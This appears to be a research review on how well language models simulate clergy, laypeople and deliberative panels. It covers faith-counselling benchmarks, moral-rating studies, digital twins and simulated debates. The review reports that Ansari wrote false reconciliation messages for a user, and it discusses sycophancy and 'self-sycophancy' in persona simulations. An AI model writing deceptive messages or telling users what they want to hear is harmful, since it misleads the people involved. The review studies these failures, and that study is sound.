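Without any information about the user, Ansari did far better than the general model it runs on. With the guide, Ansari and that model scored about the same, and GPT-5.5 and Claude did better than either. The guide tells a model to help with the practical problem, refuse to assist with what is forbidden, offer a permissible alternative, and remain warm without changing its position when the user pushes back. The judges reward similar behaviour, so some of the gain from the guide comes from telling the models what the test measures.

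In one scenario, a user asks for help writing a message to cut off all contact with a mother who constantly criticises them. After the first reply, the user adds that an online speaker says Islam fully supports this when a parent does harm. GPT-5.5, which was told nothing about the user's faith at the start, provided the default answer. It gave competent advice about boundaries, then wrote a "firm, final" message ready to send, even though the user had by then mentioned Islam.

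Ansari's answer shows how instructions written for Muslim users can change a model's reply. Ansari acknowledged the user's pain and agreed that nobody has to obey a parent's harmful demands. But it distinguished refusing those demands from cutting all ties that Islam treats as binding, and it declined to write the message. The judges gave Ansari +1 and GPT-5.5 −1. The one-page guide would direct a general model towards a similar reply, since it calls for a permissible way to meet the need behind a forbidden request.

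An imam who knew the family could find out whether the criticism was hurtful nagging or part of something dangerous, which might change his advice. With the user's permission, he could speak to the mother or ask a relative to mediate. He could also suggest a period of limited contact and ask a month later how it was going. A model can recommend such steps, but it has no standing with the mother.

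Retrieval can also mislead. Another user wanted to reconcile two brothers by falsely telling each that the other had spoken of him with affection. Ansari found a real concession in the tradition that permits a well-meant lie to make peace, called the plan "highly praised" and wrote the false messages. Gemini with the guide refused and wrote truthful messages instead. Kadous and Olsen count Ansari's reply as a misuse of the text, and the judges gave it −1. But whether that score is right depends on how far the concession extends, and a Muslim scholar could conceivably side with Ansari.

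### Written standards and real clergy

One in three adults considers AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's, according to Barna Group research described in Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth*. That finding doesn't show whether the guidance resembles a pastor's. FMG-BENCH, FaithfulBench and JaleesBench don't measure that resemblance either, because they score models against a written standard of good counsel. Real clergy may depart from such a standard because they disagree with it, know something about the person, or give poor advice, and a faithful simulation would reproduce those departures.

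A written standard also works only where there is agreement within a tradition. The first Protestant set of scenarios in FaithfulBench used one guide for six denominational families, and the average score with the guide ranged from +0.79 for Lutheran scenarios to +0.32 for Methodist ones. Kadous and colleagues concluded that they were measuring which denomination the guide resembled. They then had a model answer 50 pastoral questions using the texts of seven Protestant traditions. The advice was the same on 78% of the questions and differed in substance on 16%, including some about money and the use of force. The final set uses 36 questions on which the traditions agreed. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) also describes a benchmark that leaves out doctrines without a wide Christian consensus.

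Excluding disputed questions makes the scoring fairer, but it removes the cases where the choice of adviser matters most. For example, someone who consults a simulated Mennonite and a simulated Lutheran about military service wants to hear where they disagree.

For Sunni Islam, Judaism and Catholicism, one person from each tradition checked FaithfulBench's guides and ten sample scenarios. Kadous himself was the Sunni reviewer. Chao plans to recruit three to five ministers, theologians or chaplains to score FMG-BENCH answers. Like the pastors and rabbi who rated advice in the Wharton experiment, they would judge whether an answer is good, not whether they would have given it themselves.

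Nobody appears to have scored simulated clergy against the answers of named clergy or the results of a clergy survey. Bulldog News' *The Automatic Faith Project* (2025) put the same questions about God to two pastors, ChatGPT and Gemini. It limited the chatbots to 75 words, and the pastors sometimes exceeded the limit because they found the questions too complex. Readers can compare the answers, but measuring fidelity would require many more pastors and a scoring method.

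*Relating to AI in Spiritual Care* describes a small Dutch experiment from December 2025 in which four models acted as spiritual care providers for someone sitting with a dying father. The models were fairly good at giving information and reassurance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrated moving closer and pausing before it spoke. The researchers thought the models still treated the situation as a problem to solve rather than an experience to share. They could test whether this distinguishes models from chaplains by giving chaplains the same scenario and having readers compare the replies without knowing who wrote them.

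### Testing simulated clergy against a survey

Existing surveys could provide the human answers for a larger test. For *Clergy and Congregations in a Time of Transformation*, the Public Religion Research Institute surveyed 3,066 clergy who lead congregations in the seven largest mainline Protestant denominations in the United States, including the United Methodist and Episcopal churches. Researchers could use silicon sampling to simulate these clergy, giving a model facts such as each person's denomination, age and region, and compare its answers with the real ones within each denomination.

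Suppose that 60% of the clergy in one denomination approve of some policy, 25% disapprove and 15% are unsure, while a model's simulated clergy split 90%, 10% and 0%. The differences are 30, 15 and 15 points. Half their sum is 30, which means that 30% of the simulated clergy would have to change their answers to match the real distribution. If the denomination's churchgoers split 45%, 40% and 15%, their distance from the real clergy is only 15 points. The churchgoers' answers would then be a better guide to the clergy's views than the model's answers.

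Churchgoers are a useful baseline but a poor substitute for clergy. PRRI's *Clergy are more Democratic and ideologically liberal* (2023) reports that mainline clergy hold more progressive views than white mainline churchgoers on many questions. Earlier research cited by Wingate and colleagues found that the opinions models express on American policy resemble those of young, educated liberals. A model could therefore match mainline clergy fairly well with the answers it gives by default, so the researchers would also need to test a model without a persona, as proposed for Appiah.

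They would also need clergy from more conservative traditions. *Introducing the NSRL* (2022) describes the National Survey of Religious Leaders, a nationally representative survey of American clergy across the religious spectrum. It asks about mental health and the end of life as well as politics, so it comes closer to what people seek counsel about.

Clergy whose views don't fit their politics or denomination would be the hardest to simulate. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models predicting survey answers rely heavily on partisan stereotypes and struggle with rarer subgroups. The models' predictions could also change when the same facts appeared in a different order. A test of simulated clergy should therefore vary the order of the facts and report separate results for people such as conservative Episcopal priests.

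A survey records what clergy think, which can differ from what they tell someone who comes for help. Researchers could add a few written cases, such as the Catholic family's decision about assisted dying, and ask clergy what they would say, what they would want to know first, and whether they would refer the person to someone else. They could then raise the same objection with everyone and see who changes their advice.

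## Simulating the moral judgments of ordinary people

Researchers can test simulated laypeople more thoroughly than simulated clergy, because large samples of ordinary people have already rated moral scenarios and answered surveys. Models predict the average rating of a clear-cut act very well, but they are much worse at predicting what a particular person thinks and why.

### The 0.95 correlation

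Dillion, Tandon and colleagues made simulated laypeople popular with *Can AI language models replace human participants* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 sixteen moral scenarios as examples, then had it rate 464 more from very immoral (−4) to very moral (+4). The scenarios came from five published papers and included yelling at a server and saving someone from being hit by a car. GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. In Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), co-author Kurt Gray asked whether researchers would still need to question people if GPT gave the same answers.

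The paper was more cautious and called the finding "just one anecdote". It noted that people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but GPT-3.5 did not, perhaps because the model missed the conflict between loyalty and sportsmanship. It also warned that a model can stand in for only a single participant, because it tends to reduce many people's judgments to the most common one.

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, which they can do without being equal. If people rate three acts −1, 0 and 2, and a model rates them −2, 0 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model's ratings are twice as extreme. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and his team found such exaggeration when they compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 situations.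 The correlations were high, but the models tended to rate good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse, and their ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 situations. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

The correlation also ignores disagreement among the raters, because each human figure is an average. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tried to replicate 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5. They could not analyse six of them because the model gave nearly the same answer every time, including to questions about moral philosophy.

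### Changing a few words

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that GPT-3.5 had done well because the scenarios resembled text in its training data. They reworded 30 of the scenarios, changing a few words or sometimes a single letter, so that each looked much the same but meant something different. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on about ten million responses from psychology experiments.

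| Act, with the original and changed words | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its *owner* / *key* | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
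| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

When a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners was changed to one to free rightfully convicted prisoners, people's average rating fell by 3.95 points, from approval to mild disapproval. Their ratings of the second campaign also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.93, which is possible with that average only if some people approved. GPT-4o-mini's rating fell by only 0.05 points, and it gave nearly the same high score all ten times it answered.

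Across all 30 scenarios, rewording changed people's average ratings by a mean of 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed by 0.42 points, GPT-3.5-Turbo's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25.

On the original wording, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. High correlations were easy to get because people's average ratings were all either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A program that gave every bad act −4 and every good act +4 would also correlate with people's averages at 0.99, even though it would rate copying an exam answer the same as shaking a baby until it nearly died.

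On the reworded scenarios, the correlations fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama. People's average ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.54, so a program that ignored the changes and repeated the original ratings would have scored 0.54. The two GPT models did no better than that, and Centaur and Llama did only slightly better.

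Members of the team behind the 0.95 result replied in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that many of the reworded scenarios made little sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. They wrote 72 new scenarios by varying the harm, help, intention and vulnerability in existing ones, and collected ratings from 727 Americans. GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3-32B matched the average ratings of the new scenarios at 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 for the existing ones. Models also matched people better on scenarios that people considered clear.

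GPT-4o-mini did badly in one study and well in the other, so the improvement can't be due only to newer models. The reply shows that models can predict average ratings of sensible scenarios they have probably never seen. It is weaker evidence about the original complaint that models follow wording more than meaning, because the new scenarios changed both. The sentence about rightfully convicted prisoners is clear, and moral advice often depends on a single word such as "rightfully".

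Answers to questions that divide people are harder to predict. Dillion and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 predict average answers in 32 countries to 36 survey questions about family values. The predictions correlated with the real averages at 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama, far below the correlations for the scenarios.

They also compared ways of estimating how much people disagree about the scenarios. Asking a model the same question 500 times and treating the replies as 500 people was consistently among the worst methods. Asking the model directly for the standard deviation, or for the share of people who would choose each rating, generally worked better.

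### The same verdict with different motives

When someone does something controversial, people judge the motive as well as the act. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tests whether models attribute the same motives as people do. In its scenario, a physician learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services that nobody provided. The physician either keeps quiet or reports it within the organisation, to the authorities or to the press. Two samples, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the physician's moral character and four possible motives. Five models rated the same scenario, answering as personas that matched the samples' demographics.

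The models largely reproduced the human ranking of the physician's character across the four choices, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.95, but they differed from people in their judgments of why the physician spoke up. The next table shows how much each rating changed, on a six-point scale, when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
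|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility to the colleague | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People thought that a physician who reported the fraud was acting from duty, but no more from a wish to help others than one who stayed silent. They also suspected the physician who reported it of more hostility towards the colleague. In every model's answers, reporting was a sign of wanting to help, and in those of three of the five models, it was a sign of less hostility than silence. People who attributed more hostility to the physician also thought less of his character, and this link was significantly weaker in the answers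 of four of the five models.

Newer models show much the same pattern. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave the scenario to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Compared with people, all four models rated a physician who reported the fraud as more eager to help others, less self-interested and less hostile.

Rating scales suggest motives that respondents might not have thought of, so Wu and Shi also looked at free-text answers. In an earlier study, 201 people read about an insurance employee whose colleagues misled customers, and wrote why they thought he acted as he did. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of them, depending on what he did, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. At most 1% of the answers from Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, mentioned such a wish. That share rose to between 55%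 and 93% when an extra sentence gave the employee a grudge.

Gemma might have represented these suspicions internally without expressing them in its answers. To check, Wu and Shi trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something. They then compared the probes' estimates with Gemma's ratings. The two agreed for self-interest and hostility, so Gemma's answers did not seem to leave out suspicions it represented internally. For duty and concern for others, Gemma's ratings were higher than the probes' estimates. The result covers one fairly small model, and the probes may not capture everything it represents.

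Someone deciding whether to report a colleague for fraud may want to know how her co-workers would react. A panel of simulated co-workers would probably be right that most people approve of reporting fraud. But it could easily miss that some co-workers would suspect her of acting on a grudge, unless she had mentioned one.

### What demographic labels leave out

To simulate a particular layperson, a model needs some information about her, and demographic information is the easiest to get. Dillion and colleagues had Llama answer the family-values questions as each of 16,000 real respondents, using facts such as age, sex, education and religion. Its answers correlated with theirs at 0.28.

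Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, got a very similar result from personas that also described personal values. They built a persona for each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey and compared its answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondent's own. The correlation was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

These figures are low partly because, in the European data, the facts in a persona accounted for only 19.2% of the variance in people's answers. Even a model that used those facts perfectly could reach a correlation of only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.192) with the real answers, and 0.28 is nearly two-thirds of that maximum.

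The models also gave too much weight to the facts they had about each persona. If a model gave each persona the average answer of people with that profile, the differences between personas would amount to 19.2% of the human variance. They amounted to 61.7% for Gemini and 46.8% for GPT-5-mini. The best-guess argument explains some of this, since choosing the most likely answer can exaggerate differences between groups. Suchecki and Florès found that the models relied heavily on whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question.

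That reliance may explain why labels sometimes have little effect. In the whistleblower study, a difference of almost 16 years in a persona's age changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points. Age isn't obviously connected with billing fraud in the way that religion is with abortion.

Language models that exaggerate the differences between groups also miss differences within them. Suchecki and Florès cite a finding by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) that language models misrepresent and flatten identity groups. Ten retired Catholic women from the same town might disagree about assisted dying because one nursed a husband through cancer and another worked in a hospice. Ten personas with only those labels have no such differences in experience, so a model will tend to give them all the view it associates with retired Catholic women.

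### Opinions tied together too tightly

Labels also affect how one person's opinions fit together. Barrie and Cerina compared the answers of demographic personas on 28 models with those in the 2024 General Social Survey. A single underlying dimension explained substantially more of the variation among the personas than among real Americans. The personas also lacked some of the smaller dimensions, which let people be, for example, conservative about sex but not about money. When Barrie and Cerina adjusted for demographic traits, the connections between opinions weakened far more in the models than in people, which suggests that the models link opinions largely through those traits.

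*Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that the median correlation between pairs of opinion questions was 0.127 among real people, 0.476 in Claude Opus 5 and between 0.64 and 0.70 in three open models. Suppose that half the population opposes abortion and half opposes higher welfare spending. If the correlation between the two opinions is r, the share of people who hold exactly one of them is (1 − r)/2. That is 44% at the human median, 26% at Claude's, and 15 to 18% at the open models'. People who oppose abortion but want higher welfare spending would therefore be common at the human median and fairly rare at the open models'.

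*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends treating simulated data as a failure if its structure is cleaner than that of human data, although researchers may welcome tidy patterns because they are easy to interpret. If the user of a simulated panel can guess a panelist's view on every issue from their view on one, the panelist is probably more consistent than a real person would be.

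### Five distortions in digital twins

An obvious remedy is to tell the model more about each person. The digital twins of Peng and colleagues, which had the person's answers to about 500 questions, were hardly more accurate than personas with 14 demographic facts. Across the 164 outcomes that they measured, Peng and colleagues identified five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 17.5% of the scale away from that of a model with no persona, but 25.2% away from the answer of the person it represented.
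- Stereotyping: the twins were closer still, at 13.2%, to personas built from demographic facts alone.
- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Ideological bias: the twins were more likely than people to say that others are fair and trustworthy, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
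- Hyper-rationality: the twins knew more than people and made fewer errors of reasoning. They also failed to show a well-known tendency to stick with a default option in a new experiment, but showed it strongly in a classic one that their training data probably covered.

The twins also predicted people's answers less accurately when one answer looked more respectable, as is often the case with moral questions. They seemed to choose the respectable answer more often.

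Even the twins' average answers were not very precise, differing from people's averages by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that a sample of about ten people would estimate an average roughly as well. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

### What interviews add

Park and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from interviews with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer asked each person about their life story and subjects such as family, work and experiences of arrest. Park and colleagues have since rebuilt the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and compared several kinds of information about the same people. They removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interviews.

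| Source of the answers | Match with the person on 150 survey questions |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, no model | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone is 20.2 percentage points less accurate than people are at matching their own answers. Giving the model demographic facts about a person closes about 5% of this gap, interviews close half, and interviews combined with survey answers close two-thirds. Simulations that used both interviews and survey answers also resembled the person more than they resembled the model's generic answers, while those based on demographics did not.

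Interviews may help because they contain facts that demographic labels don't imply. A 60-year-old Republican whose brother went to prison may view the courts differently from his neighbours, and a model can take that into account only if its input mentions the brother. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained direct answers to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

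Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bulleted summaries, which kept the facts but lost the person's way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. They also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the questions it would be tested on. It reached 75.2% accuracy with interviews and survey answers, but 62.2% with only demographic facts. Training therefore helped little without information about the person beyond demographics.

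Richer information also weakened the correlations between simulated opinions. The average correlation between survey questions was 0.12 among participants, 0.36 among demographic personas and 0.21 among simulations given interviews and survey answers. The standard deviation of the simulated answers rose from 70% of the human figure to 87%. Across eight such distortions, the combined information typically closed about half the gap between demographic personas and people.

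The kind of information probably explains the difference from Peng and colleagues' result more than the amount does. More than half of their questions came from personality tests, and many of the others tested reasoning or economic preferences, but the new studies asked about subjects such as luxury goods, online privacy and algorithmic hiring. Park and colleagues predicted answers about politics, religion and family from interviews and survey answers that covered much the same areas. A newer model is unlikely to be the main reason, since the open Qwen model reached 69.0% with the same information and no extra training.

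*MetaPersona* (2026) supports this reading. It describes a method that uses published social science to choose a persona's traits. The method helped most where answers depended on traits that demographics don't capture, such as programmers' feelings about AI tools. It made no difference where the known link between trait and answer was weak, as between education and support for redistribution. Suchecki and Florès, however, warn that extra detail may make a persona's answers more predictable without bringing them closer to those of the person it simulates.

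Simulating a layperson may not require a two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes, accuracy was still 67.1%. A user could interview a friend for that long, with her permission. However, simulations based on a short paragraph people wrote about themselves were no more accurate than those based on demographic facts.

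Interviews did not help predict how people behaved when real money was at stake. Participants played five economic games, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. Simulations given people's interviews and survey answers were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic personas and 0.28 for a program that predicted the average choice for everyone. The simulations' choices were also closer than people's to those that would earn the most money. A model given someone's statements about fairness may therefore still mispredict how much she would give away.

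The survey questions also asked for people's opinions but not their reasons. Researchers could give interviewees the whistleblower scenario and ask why they think the physician acted as he did. Comparing each person's explanation with their simulation's would show whether giving a model someone's life history leads it to include the suspicions that models otherwise leave out.

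## Simulated panels compared with real deliberation

In most tests of simulated people, researchers question each persona alone. Members of a real panel listen to one another, and some change their minds. For example, a philosopher might drop an objection after a hospital chaplain describes what a family is going through. Even if every persona started with the same opinion as the person it simulates, the simulated panel could reach a different conclusion from the real one, because a persona might change its opinion when the real person would not, or keep it when the real person would change.

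*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a simulated public. Its members must hold the opinions of the population they represent, and their discussion must affect their conclusions. A transcript alone can't show that it did, because a model can write "I see your point" and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

### Debaters who drift toward the model's view

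In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to simulate debates between Republicans and Democrats on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. As each debate went on, the personas rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. A third speaker, described only as "You are an American", showed the model's default view. The partisans moved toward this speaker's position, mostly in the first round, and they still moved toward the model's default view when the third speaker was absent.

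Pairs of simulated Republicans also became more moderate when they talked to each other. In an English study that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite, groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised instead.

To test whether the model's own leaning caused the drift, they trained another model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers it had written as a Republican. The default speaker's final rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to between 0.4 and 5.1, depending on the kind of training. On the topics they plotted, the partisans shifted in the same direction as the default speaker, although their persona descriptions had not changed. The study did not test whether the personas would drift without one another. Jang and colleagues added that test, using the same debate format.

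### What 640 simulated Koreans thought

Before any debate, Jang and colleagues asked 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from two national surveys. Each persona had a written life story and had to choose between two positions, such as putting environmental protection or economic growth first. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-6-sol.

Across demographic groups, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points. Practically every persona preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. Across questions, the average gap was 31 points, whereas assuming an even split on every question would have given a gap of only about 9 points.

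As with the simulated philosophers, some of this would be explained if GPT-6-sol gave every persona the likeliest answer. Someone who gave every persona the majority view on all eight questions would have missed by 41 points, more than GPT-6-sol did. But on three of the questions, most of GPT-6-sol's personas backed the less popular position, which that guesser would never do.

The personas also often got group differences wrong. When one group of real Koreans favoured a position more than another group did, the personas reproduced the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. They did no better when the real groups differed by more than five points, getting the direction right in 14 of 39 comparisons and reversing it in 19. Five other models had average gaps of 23 to 31 points, and none got more than 51 of the 110 directions right.

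### Debates with the other speakers removed

For the debates, Jang and colleagues put six personas in each group, three on each side according to their survey answers. Each persona read the whole transcript and spoke once per round for three rounds. The researchers surveyed each persona on its position before the debate and after each round, and kept these answers out of the transcript.

The results looked like deliberation. Between 35 and 50% of the personas changed sides, and on six of seven questions the even split became a clear majority. (On the eighth question, too few personas held one of the positions to form balanced groups.) According to two other models used as judges, speakers increasingly answered specific points that others had made. Personas had given an average of 2.3 distinct reasons after their first turn and 4.1 by the end.

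Jang and colleagues then reran the debates as monologues, in which each persona saw only its own earlier statements. If the majorities had formed because personas listened to each other, the monologues should not have produced them. The next table shows the percentage of personas choosing the first of the two positions, which started at 50% in every group.

| Positions | Koreans surveyed | GPT-6-sol with no persona | Personas after debate | Personas after monologue |
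|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth first | 68% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Penalties or voluntary effort | 54% | 18% | 42% | 33% |
| Flood and heat defences or renewables | 70% | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Renewable technology or recycling | 51% | 100% | 25% | 24% |
| More childcare or a better curriculum | 58% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| Tax breaks or cash for families | 56% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Easier home loans or reserved housing | 53% | 49% | 95% | 93% |

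The personas reached almost the same majorities in monologue, without hearing anyone else, as they did in debate. In five of the six models, the average difference was less than one persona in a group of six.

Similar averages can hide some influence, since other speakers might push one group toward a position and another away from it. Jang and colleagues therefore also compared each group's debate with its own monologue, and reran the monologue to see how much results varied by chance. Beyond that variation, hearing others changed the final count by about a third of a persona per group. Most of this effect came from the question about penalties, on which the personas had disagreed most in the survey.

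The majorities appeared only when the personas wrote out their views. To check whether inconsistent answers alone could explain them, Jang and colleagues repeated the survey without letting the personas speak. GPT-6-sol changed 16% of its answers, but the groups stayed close to an even split, so inconsistency alone doesn't explain the majorities.

The starting balance of views made little difference either. On most questions, GPT-6-sol's groups ended in much the same place whether all six personas began on one side, all six on the other, or three on each. In some of GPT-6-luna's groups, all six personas wanted a better curriculum at the start and more childcare at the end.

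This resembles the drift that Taubenfeld and colleagues found, except that on two questions in the table, flood defences and renewable technology, the personas ended up on the opposite side from the model with no persona. A model's answer without a persona therefore does not always predict where its simulated panels will end up.

### Reminding personas of their positions

In the ordinary debates, the prompt did not include a persona's answer to the first survey. When Jang and colleagues added one line restating that answer to the first-round prompt, the share of GPT-6-sol personas that changed sides fell from 48% to zero. In the other five models, it fell from 40–49% to 1–15%. The results for GPT-6-sol were similar when the researchers assigned positions at random in line with national opinion, so a position's fit with a persona's profile was not the only reason the persona held firm.

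A further test showed that seeing their own earlier statements kept the personas on their assigned side. Personas that had argued that side in an opening statement never switched. When the researchers hid a persona's own statements from it before the private survey, 47% changed sides. Hiding the statements of a colleague on the same side had no effect.

People in a discussion usually remember what they thought an hour earlier. A persona that isn't reminded of its earlier view may be answering afresh, so much of its apparent change of mind may not be real. But a persona that is reminded may treat the reminder as an instruction, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. Neither setup shows a persona weighing its earlier view against what someone else has said.

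### The Shin-Kori poll

A deliberative poll surveys people before and after they study balanced information and discuss it. In 2017, a deliberative poll in South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues simulated this poll with 498 personas for each model. They took each persona's age, sex, province, occupation and party from a real respondent to the first survey, and chose respondents who matched the panel in initial opinion, sex and age.

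The personas answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After reading | After debate | After monologue | After debate with real first answer restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
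| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but in every model's simulation a majority favored halting it after the debate. The closest simulated debate missed the panel's final figure by about 10 points, while a prediction that the panel would not move from its first survey would have missed by 2.2 points.

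Reminding the personas of respondents' real first answers brought the simulated final figures closer to the real ones, but mainly because the personas took whichever side they were told they supported. Among personas whose reminder contradicted the view they had formed after reading, 88 to 100% ended up on the side given in the reminder.

The personas reproduced group differences better here than in the national surveys. Depending on the model, their answers matched which of two groups was more supportive in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Their profiles listed party affiliation, which the earlier personas' profiles did not, and this may have helped.

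The percentages in the table leave out undecided people, who made up 35.8% of the real panel at the start and only 3.3% by the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. Deliberation had a large effect on the panel, but the undecided split in roughly the same proportions as everyone else. When the personas could also choose to reserve judgment, between 11% and 67% did so at the start and up to 27% after the debate.

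Jang and colleagues also tested whether the source of an argument mattered by showing each persona the same argument against its position under different labels. With no label, 74.5% of GPT-6-sol's personas switched sides. The share fell to 33.5% when the argument was attributed to an expert and to 18.1% when it was attributed to another participant, but rose to 92.6% when it was presented as the persona's own last statement. In all six models, the argument persuaded fewer personas when labelled as another participant's than when unlabelled, which helps to explain why hearing other speakers made so little difference. The researchers did not run this test on people, who may also discount some sources.

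All six models had learned the outcome of the real poll, which might have distorted their answers. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with a fictional plant name. No model's answers came more than two points closer to the panel's, and three models' answers moved further away.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the real panel met for three days, with expert presentations, questions and moderators, while the personas exchanged a few sentences. Individual answers to the final survey are also unavailable, so the study could compare only totals, not who changed their mind.

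### America in One Room

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared language-model personas with participants in America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters read balanced briefings, met in small groups and questioned competing experts. They built a persona for each voter from 13 facts, such as party, age and income. Each persona answered survey questions, read a briefing, and answered the questions again without seeing its earlier answers. GPT-5.1 simulated all 526 people on 72 questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash simulated all of them on 20 questions, and three other models simulated 100 people on 20 questions.

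The main results concern five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether "those people" don't know enough. The table shows the average change on a 0-to-10 scale, where an increase means more hostility.

| | Change in hostility | Wali and Tayyab's description |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
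| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |

Balanced information made Americans at the real event less hostile to their political opponents, but it made GPT-5.1's personas more hostile. Among Llama's personas, hostility fell almost seven times as much as it did at the real event. GPT-5.1's personas moved in the wrong direction on four of the five questions about the other party, but on only 12 of the 47 about policy.

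Wali and Tayyab call the underlying problem "self-sycophancy": the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the information it has received. In ordinary sycophancy, a model tends to tell users what they seem to want to hear. On this account, GPT-5.1 treats a political briefing as a cue to act like its stereotype of a partisan, who dislikes opponents.

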